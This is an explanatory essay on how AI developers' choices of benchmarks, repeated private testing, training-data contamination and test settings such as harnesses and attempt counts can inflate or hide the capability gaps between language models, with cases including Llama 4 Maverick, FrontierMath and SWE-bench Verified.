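In the simplest IRT formula, p = σ(θ − δ), the probability of a correct answer p depends on ability θ minus question difficulty δ. Suppose A's ability exceeds B's by one unit. On a hard question whose difficulty equals B's ability, B has a 50% chance of answering correctly and A has a 73% chance. On an easy question that B answers correctly 95% of the time, B's odds are 19 to 1. One unit of ability multiplies the odds by 2.72, so A's odds are about 52 to 1, or 98%. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 23 percentage points on the hard question and 3 on the easy one.

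Very hard tests have a similar effect, because both models score near zero. If A gets 5% of the answers right, B gets about 2%. The gap is widest, at 24.5 points, when the test's difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities.

If a developer reports five hard tests of this kind, the average gap is 23 points. Replacing four of them with easy tests cuts it to 7, and replacing all five cuts it to 3. Few announcements present results as error rates, but readers who look at them would be harder to mislead, since B makes 5 errors per hundred easy questions, more than two and a half times A's 1.9.

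Easy tests also make a gap harder to distinguish from chance. On a test with 200 easy questions, the 3-point difference is only 1.7 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the difference), which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. On 200 hard questions, the 23-point difference is almost five times its standard error. A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" on the easy test, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the models are equally capable.

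Saturation alone can't explain why Claude 3's lead over GPT-4 was only 0.4 points on MMLU, where both models scored above 86%, but 14.8 points on GPQA, where they scored 50% and 36%. If it could, the formula implies that the odds ratio would be the same on both tests, but it was about 1.04 on MMLU and 1.8 on GPQA. The two tests probably measured different abilities, and mistakes in MMLU's answer key may have held both models' scores down. Comparing the odds is therefore a useful check before attributing a small gap on an easy test to saturation.

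### The best of many tries

A developer can also run one test many times and publish the best result. This exposes readers to the winner's curse. In an auction for an oil field of unknown value, the winning company is likely to be the one that overestimated the value most, so it tends to pay too much. A test score likewise depends on both ability and luck, and the highest of many scores is likely to reflect good luck.

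Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model, and each copy's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of s. On average, the best score exceeds the true value by 0.56s for two copies, 1.54s for ten, 2.0s for 27 and 2.25s for 50. The first few extra copies add most of the benefit.

Most of the evidence on this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another would be expected to win about 64% of the votes between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers had tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they preferred. Several of the researchers worked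 at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

Singh and colleagues counted the variants by collecting votes between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 on the image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. The method is approximate because a model can give the wrong name. The period also included Meta's preparations for releasing Llama 4, and other developers may have tested just as heavily before their own launches.

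The researchers then entered models of their own. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That 38-point lead corresponds to winning only about 55% of the votes, but it separated the two variants by many places in the ranking because so many models had similar scores.

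LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the winner's curse comes from ordinary noise. The reported interval of about 21 points either way implies a standard deviation of roughly 11. With that much noise, the higher score of two identical copies would overstate the model's rating by about 6 points on average, and the highest of 27 by about 22. The 38-point difference between the two larger variants is harder to attribute to chance, since it is just over twice its standard error.

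LMArena made a better objection to the paper's simulation, pointing out that Singh and colleagues had chosen the variance themselves. The simulation therefore shows that a gain exists but not how large it was on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues stated in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures must come from different assumptions, because more tries can't produce a smaller gain under the same ones. By the formula above, the first implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

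The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. New votes do remove gains that come from luck. If the final rating pools all votes equally, 3,000 votes after release would halve an 11-point excess, and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1 point.

But fresh votes don't remove real differences between variants. LMArena considers this a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the winning variant is better in general. If it is only better at pleasing voters, its rating will stay high however many votes arrive and will mislead readers who take it as a measure of general ability.

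The two sides also disagreed about fairness. The paper described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. The operators replied that they had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Equal access would be fairer to developers, but readers would still not see the losing scores. The programmer Simon Willison made this criticism after the operators stressed in an earlier reply that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. That rule lets a developer see all the scores before choosing which model to release.

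The operators changed some of their rules. From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* made the score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* label any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Developers can still test several variants privately, receive the results privately and withdraw variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a limit of, for example, three variants at a time. Given the noise in their experiment, choosing the best of three identical copies would overstate the rating by about 9 points, compared with 22 for the best of 27.

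### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta advertised the model's value for money with an LMArena rating of 1417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style, a correction that tries to separate an answer's content from its presentation. The released version entered the leaderboard a few days later in 32nd place. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the released version 132 points on its composite index, which placed it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time and just 4 points above a model Meta had released in July 2024. Anyone who judged Meta's distance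 from its rivals by the rating of 1417 would have greatly underestimated it.

New votes could not have corrected this error, because they would have gone to a model the public couldn't obtain. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the released version to the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its policy. Arena's current rules require developers to confirm in writing that a model rated before release is identical to the one they will release.

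Meta had some defence because the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and it had labelled the model experimental, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. A careful reader of the announcement could have noticed the label. But readers also needed to know that the rating might not apply to the model they could download, and Meta did not explain this.

In January 2026, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had used "different models for different benchmarks to give better results", and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes the interview as part of a wider attack on Meta's management by LeCun,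 who was leaving to found a company.

People inside a developer rarely make such statements, and this one is better evidence of intent than any pattern of missing scores. But in the quoted remarks, LeCun doesn't identify the benchmarks or say how much the scores changed. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) calls the case an "admitted manipulation of benchmark results". That fairly describes LeCun's account, but Meta itself had admitted only to using an experimental version on LMArena.

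Using different models for different benchmarks inflates results more than choosing one model and reporting all its scores. Suppose a developer has five variants that are equally good on average, and each variant's score on any one benchmark varies around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. Choosing the variant with the best average over ten benchmarks raises that average by about 1.1 points. Choosing the best variant separately for each benchmark raises every score by about 3.5 points, and no single variant achieved all the scores in the resulting table.

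### Whether readers can treat silence as bad news

Readers could undo much of this distortion by assuming that any missing score is bad. According to a well-known economic argument, they should, and developers would then have no reason to hide scores. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers.

Suppose a model's score on a test is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, and only the developer knows it. If readers assume that a silent developer scored 70, the average, developers with 80 or 90 will publish to be recognised as better. Readers who realise this will lower their estimate for silent developers to 60, the average of the remaining scores. A developer with 70 then publishes too, which lowers the estimate to 55, so a developer with 60 also publishes. In the end only a developer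 with 50 stays silent, and readers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

The argument depends on several premises. One is that developers cannot publish false scores. This holds fairly well for AI benchmarks, at least when outsiders can rerun the test. Chan, who is otherwise sceptical of launch announcements, considers specific claims about benchmark scores almost always correct. Another premise is that publishing costs almost nothing, which is true once the developer has a score.

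To interpret a missing result, readers also need to know whether the developer would prefer a high or a low score. A developer presumably wants a high score on a mathematics test, but may prefer a low one on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for such tests, warn that some companies report results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes the models seem less dangerous. The missing result would then be a higher score, so a rule that fills every blank with a low score would mislead readers.

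The premise that fails most clearly is that readers know the developer has a result. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that unraveling stops if the developer might have nothing to report. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test in the example, and that readers can't tell which half. The silent developers now include those with no score, whose models would average 70, and those hiding a 50 or a 60. Together, their models average about 66, so a developer with a 60 is better off staying silent, while one with a 70 still publishes. Readers therefore estimate that a model that scored 50 would score about 66. They give the same estimate for the model of an honest developer that never ran the test, about 4 points below the average for untested models. Even if only a fifth of developers had skipped the test, readers would expect a silent developer's model to score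 about 61, so a developer with a 60 would still benefit from hiding it.

Developers used 231 different benchmarks in their 2025 announcements, and running them can be expensive, so a missing score often means that nobody ran the test. If readers see developer B ahead of developer A by 2.3 points on five tests, they can't tell whether B ran only those five or ran 20 and published the best five. The lead may be real in the first case, but B probably trails by 5 points in the second. Leaderboards have the same problem when developers test private variants, because a rating looks the same whether it was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

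The argument also requires readers to draw the right conclusion from silence, and many don't. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments. One participant saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to reveal it, and another then guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. The first participant could not lie, so the theory predicted nearly complete disclosure. But participants revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and those guessing tended to guess too high when the number was withheld. Their guesses improved with repeated feedback on the hidden numbers.

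Naive readers can stop unraveling even when everyone knows that the developer has a score. Suppose half of readers take silence to mean an average score of 70, while the other half correctly infer that the hidden scores are 50 and 60 and so estimate 55. The average estimate is then 62.5, so a developer with a score of 60 again gains by hiding it. Readers of launch announcements also rarely get the kind of feedback that helped in the laboratory, because many missing scores never become public.

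Some readers do notice when a developer leaves out tests. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, Chan saw that the announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four. The suspicion was reasonable but unconfirmed, and to form it Chan had to compare the two companies' announcements line by line.

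A missing score is most informative on a test that nearly every developer reports, because readers notice the omission and have good reason to think the developer has an unpublished score. Chan wrote in 2024 that developers rarely left out standard tests such as MMLU. But models keep improving while a test is becoming standard. By the time competition forces every developer to publish a score, the test may be so easy that even a large difference in ability produces a gap of only a few points.

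## Contamination and training toward public tests

A developer that publishes every score can still mislead readers if its model's training data included the test questions. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from much of the web, so this can happen unintentionally. The effect on the apparent capability gap depends on whether the rival's model was trained on the same questions.

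### What contamination is and is not

A model's training data is contaminated when it contains test questions or close copies of them. In the simplest case, a web crawler gathering training data also picks up a benchmark file, including the answers.

Training on material that resembles a test is different from contamination. A developer might write thousands of new school mathematics problems in the style of a benchmark without copying any of the benchmark's own problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as malpractice. Models first learn to predict text, and developers are supposed to turn that into an ability to answer questions.

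Developers can also let a test shape a model without training on anything like it, by using benchmark scores to choose among model versions or training data mixtures. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as models whose developers chose training data this way. Keeping the questions secret does not fully prevent this, because repeated scoring on the same held-out test also gives the developer information about it, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes.

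### Equal and unequal inflation

Suppose model A can solve 70% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them in training, and model B can solve 64%. Suppose also that a model always correctly answers questions it saw in training, and that the leaked questions are no easier or harder than the rest.

| | No leak | Both saw 20% of the questions | Only B saw 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70.0% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
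| Model B | 64.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| A's lead | +6.0 | +4.8 | −1.2 |

Equal exposure to leaked questions inflates both scores but leaves A ahead. The lead narrows a little because B would have missed more of those questions and so gains more from having seen them. If only B saw leaked questions, it overtakes A once it has seen just over a sixth of the test. Evidence that the models are contaminated is therefore little help in judging a gap unless it also shows how much each model gained.

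Contamination can distort estimates of the time lag between developers even when they are equally careful to keep test questions out of their training data. A public test has had longer to spread into the training data of a follower's new model than into that of the leader's older one. The follower may therefore match the older score partly through exposure to the test, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

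### Ways of detecting it

A developer can search its own training data for text that overlaps with a test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search, which checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks.

Most filters catch only identical passages. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. They then ran published filters on the duplicates. The filter OpenAI described for GPT-4, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the duplicates for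 CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. No other filter removed more, and all of them together removed 11%. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

Outsiders who can't see the training data can test for contamination by rewriting the questions. A model that memorised an answer should fail when the wording or the numbers change. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, showed this under controlled conditions by training small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. With enough copies, the models scored close to the maximum on the original questions, but their scores on versions with different wording or numbers stayed at about zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

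But rewriting a benchmark's questions can't expose a model that learned their recurring pattern, because the new versions follow the same pattern. The new questions may also be accidentally harder, which would lower even an uncontaminated model's score. Comparing public scores with scores on a held-out test, such as CAISI's PortBench, has a similar weakness, because a drop might come from contamination on the public test or from the two tests measuring different skills. Comparing the drop with a rival model's drop helps, since a harder test should lower both models' scores.

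Another approach is to test whether a model has memorized a benchmark, for instance by hiding part of a question and asking the model to supply it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed hidden answer options from MMLU 57% of the time. Correct guesses suggest that the model was exposed to the test, but they don't show how much the exposure raised its score, and contamination is still possible when the model guesses wrong. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most automatic detectors did little better than chance on advanced reasoning models that had been deliberately contaminated.

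Outsiders can seldom correct a score gap between models for contamination. They would need to know which test questions were in each model's training data, how often they appeared, and what the model would have scored without them. Leading developers don't publish the data needed to work this out.

### How many points contamination is worth

Exact copies of a test in the training text may do little to raise scores if they are rare. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, ten or fewer copies left accuracy near its starting level, and scores jumped only at around 100 copies. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Leading models train on trillions of words, so accidental copies make up a far smaller share of their training text. But larger models in the experiment gained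 more from the same number of copies, and leading models are thousands of times larger than those.

Reworded copies are much more common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's initial training text and all of its later training data, using a language model to judge the closest matches. They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. The later training data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed this mistake. Readers know about it only because the team publishes its data, so it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is worse than closed models.

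The same researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. To measure the effect on scores, they trained three models on data that included duplicates, at that rate, of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. On the other half, which had no duplicates in the added data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained on clean data, a difference larger than many of the leads that developers advertise.

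The result is less certain for real training runs. The rate came from one benchmark, but its effect was tested on another, which had no natural duplicates in the data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version got worse with further training. In a separate experiment, reworded ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no benefit and sometimes lowered scores. The size of the inflation evidently varies a lot between benchmarks, so subtracting a standard 10 points from a suspect score would not reliably correct it.

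### Giving every model the same practice

Outsiders who can't find out how much developers trained each model for a benchmark can try to equalize that training. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), has developed a way to do this with several colleagues. Testers train every model on the same set of practice questions before giving it the test. This lets less prepared models catch up, since models already trained for the test gain little.

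Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones led by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After the researchers trained all the models on the same practice material, both leads shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. Memorised questions probably weren't the main cause. On two other tests, the newer models had no lead until the researchers put the questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format, which suggests that they were better at multiple choice. These models are old now, and the result doesn't show that later gains have the same explanation.

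Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ (tau) to measure how well two benchmarks agree. It is 1 when both rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The method raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

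Equal practice would also leave less room for selective disclosure, because uneven preparation seems to cause much of the variation in gaps from one test to the next. A single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after practice, compared with 70% before, so one number describes the models better once they have practiced.

The method multiplies the cost of testing, many benchmarks have no practice questions, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the evidence doesn't cover the leading models that most disputes are about. Scores also depend on the choice of practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on four different practice sets, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more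 than 16 points.

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs no practice set. A model trains on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, treating its own most frequent answer to each question as correct. Although this means practising on the test itself, models did almost equally well on a half of the test that they had not practised on. Wang and Heckel used the method to compare a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with versions that other researchers had trained further. Those versions had led the original by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after equal practice. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, kept its advantage.

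### When practice is real learning

Someone who practises for a driving test usually becomes a better driver, and a model trained on thousands of programming exercises may become a better programmer. Users also get the model as released, so one already prepared for a task is more useful to them at first than an unprepared one, even if the second could catch up. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that compares models after equal practice, asks whether one would rather have a weaker student who crammed or a stronger one who came unprepared. It favours the stronger student, which suits people who plan to train a model further on their own data. Others may reasonably prefer the model that is already prepared.

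Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader version of this objection, that developers could train models on every common task so that nothing important is unfamiliar. They accept that this could produce useful models, but reply that covering familiar tasks may not be the same as handling new ones.

When a model practises on one benchmark, a second can show whether it learned a general skill, which raises both scores, or just the practised benchmark, which raises only that score. The second benchmark should test the same skill with questions from another source that the model has not practised on, and the model should already score well above chance on it. For example, training on reworded MBPP exercises raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, from 55% to 67%, which suggests the model learned a general skill. Training on reworded MuSR stories raised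 the MuSR score by about 20 points and left the score on a test of detective puzzles unchanged. This is weaker evidence that the model learned only the benchmark, because it was already near chance on the detective puzzles and a modest improvement might not have shown up in its score. For a claimed gap between two developers, the equivalent check is whether the lead on a popular benchmark also appears on a similar, less popular one.

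### Who had access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI kept unpublished, which should have protected it from contamination. In late 2024, OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly by citing its FrontierMath results, and it then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 held-out problems. Epoch was still finalising those 50 when it published the clarification. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't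 know about this arrangement. Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them more and that its contract had allowed it to say an AI company was the sponsor.

According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but it could have kept the promise and still used the problems to choose among versions of a model, an option its rivals did not have. Inflated scores distort the gap between developers when access is unequal, as it was here.

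In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. More computing time, tools or repeated attempts could explain the higher scores, so the scores alone don't show whether there was contamination.

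Comparing a model's score on the 50 held-out problems with its score on the other 250 is a direct but insensitive check for inflation. If the model solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so inflation would have to reach about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance.

FrontierMath also contained many errors, and Epoch released a corrected version on June 12, 2026, after an audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 deleted problems in the three easier tiers, and 12 corrected and 7 deleted in the hardest. That is 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, which matches the share given in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The corrections raised scores for all models but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors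 in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcement. The errors had apparently lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts, so they distorted the rankings much less than the scores.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Exposure and faulty questions compound each other on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created this set of 500 software problems in 2024 by having engineers check an older benchmark, and developers came to report scores on it at most major launches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting these scores and urged others to do the same.

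OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task didn't specify, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the task didn't include. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be around 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

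GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is worth 6 points on the full benchmark. On one of these, its written reasoning included a parameter that the task didn't mention but the hidden tests required, along with the software version that introduced it. This may be ordinary knowledge of a popular program rather than a memory of the test. Either way, GPT-5.2 earned credit that an equally skilled programmer without that knowledge would have missed.

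OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized material, over up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced fixes or task text for some problems, occasionally word for word. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but the examples don't show which of the three models gained most, so they can't be used to correct the gaps between the models' scores. OpenAI didn't test any Chinese or European models.

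OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Under the same questioning, models showed fewer and milder signs of having memorized it, and none reproduced a complete fix.

### Automated audits

Having six engineers review each problem is too expensive for most benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The agent reads a task's instructions, software environment and scoring rules, and reports anything that could make a correct solution fail or a wrong one pass. The researchers ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including some that Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax had cited in recent launches.

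The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was lowest in mathematics (13%) and coding (14%), where checking an answer is relatively simple, and highest in medicine and safety (about 42% each). People reviewed 56 of the major problems, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the flagged tasks, about 19% of tasks would actually have major problems. The agent also flagged the two SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had used as its main examples of bad tests, without having seen OpenAI's post.

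Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed some models' ranks. Some of this rise is expected, because models often fail flawed tasks. The changes in rank matter more for capability gaps, because they mean the flaws did not affect all models equally. An auditor built on one competitor's model might also overlook flaws that favour that competitor. Repeating the audit with other developers' models would show whether it does.

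## Test settings and what a model can do when used well

The same model can get very different scores under different test settings, even on sound questions that no model has seen before. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another, at the same level of reasoning effort. The main difference was that the second harness preserved the model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

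Elicitation means choosing a model's prompt, tools and compute budget to get its best performance. A score depends on the model and on its harness, prompt, tools, token budget, number of attempts and safeguards. A gap between two published scores therefore reflects differences in both ability and elicitation. If two equally good models would each gain 10 points from careful elicitation but only one receives it, that model appears to lead by 10 points.

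### What each setting does

The prompt is the easiest setting to change. For the mathematics tests in its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. That is a large effect on tests where every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95%. If CAISI had used a plain prompt for GLM-5.2 alone, it might have found a gap in mathematics, where its published results show almost none. CAISI did not report whether the prompt helped the American models as much.

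Prompts matter less on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes an experiment with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Different prompts and randomness settings gave average scores from 74% to 80%, but scores from repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

The harness has a larger effect, especially on agentic tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Epoch also found that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness, so a poor harness can widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

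OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can lower a model's score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

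ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on non-public games using two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the provider's harness uses OpenAI's memory features. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
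| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness and by about 3 with the provider's. The effect of one setting can therefore depend on another, so readers can't correct a score by adding a fixed number of points for each. More effort didn't always help. With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no effort as with a little effort.

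OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed the 99.9% result beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. Sol's score came from the official harness, and Opus 5's apparently did too. When all three use the official harness, Astra is still far ahead, but its lead over Opus 5 shrinks from 70 points to 32, and its lead over Sol from 92 points to 55.

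Tools such as a calculator, a code interpreter or web search usually raise scores. A model with web access may sometimes score higher only because it finds the test questions and answers online, so testers who allow searching have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

Budgets limit how much a model can read, write or do on each task. A tight budget lowers scores, especially for models that need many steps. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task and a million for each PortBench task. Each output token counts as one weighted token, each new input token adds 0.23, and each token of total input adds 0.02, so a model that keeps rereading a long record gradually uses up its budget. CAISI noted that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' and suggested that the budget, harness and prompt were the likely reasons.

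A limit can also exaggerate a developer's progress. On OpenAI's test of exploiting recent software vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol kept reaching the test's limit of 300 turns, and scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 7 times Sol's lower score and about 3.4 times its higher one.

Testing a model several times on each question can raise or lower its score, depending on how the tester combines the attempts. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding in all four. The tester can also score only the model's most frequent answer, which helps if its wrong answers vary but not if it keeps making the same mistake.

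When Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it published a chart comparing the model with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Grok 3's score came from a majority vote, which took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, while o3-mini-high's score came from a single attempt. OpenAI employees objected that their model was ahead when both had one attempt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those compared OpenAI's own models. The 64-attempt score was a legitimate measure of what Grok 3 could do with more computing, but it could not support a claim about the gap between the two models unless o3-mini-high also had 64 attempts.

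Safeguards lower scores when a model refuses a task or a filter blocks it. To measure maximum capability, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards (the filters around a model), but kept the refusals that developers had trained into the models. This suits a comparison of ability, but the public gets the American models with filters. In a separate test of ten exploit-development tasks with the public safeguards on, GLM-5.2 never refused. For that kind of work, the gap between GLM-5.2 and what the public can get from American companies may be smaller than the gap in capability scores.

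The effect of safeguards also varies by subject. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on office tasks, only 2% of them were passed to its weaker fallback, Claude Opus 4.8. But OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry comparisons because the models refused most of the questions. On ExploitGym, another test of exploiting vulnerabilities, OpenAI listed scores from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, in the Fable columns. This favoured Anthropic, and a Fable customer could not expect the same result.

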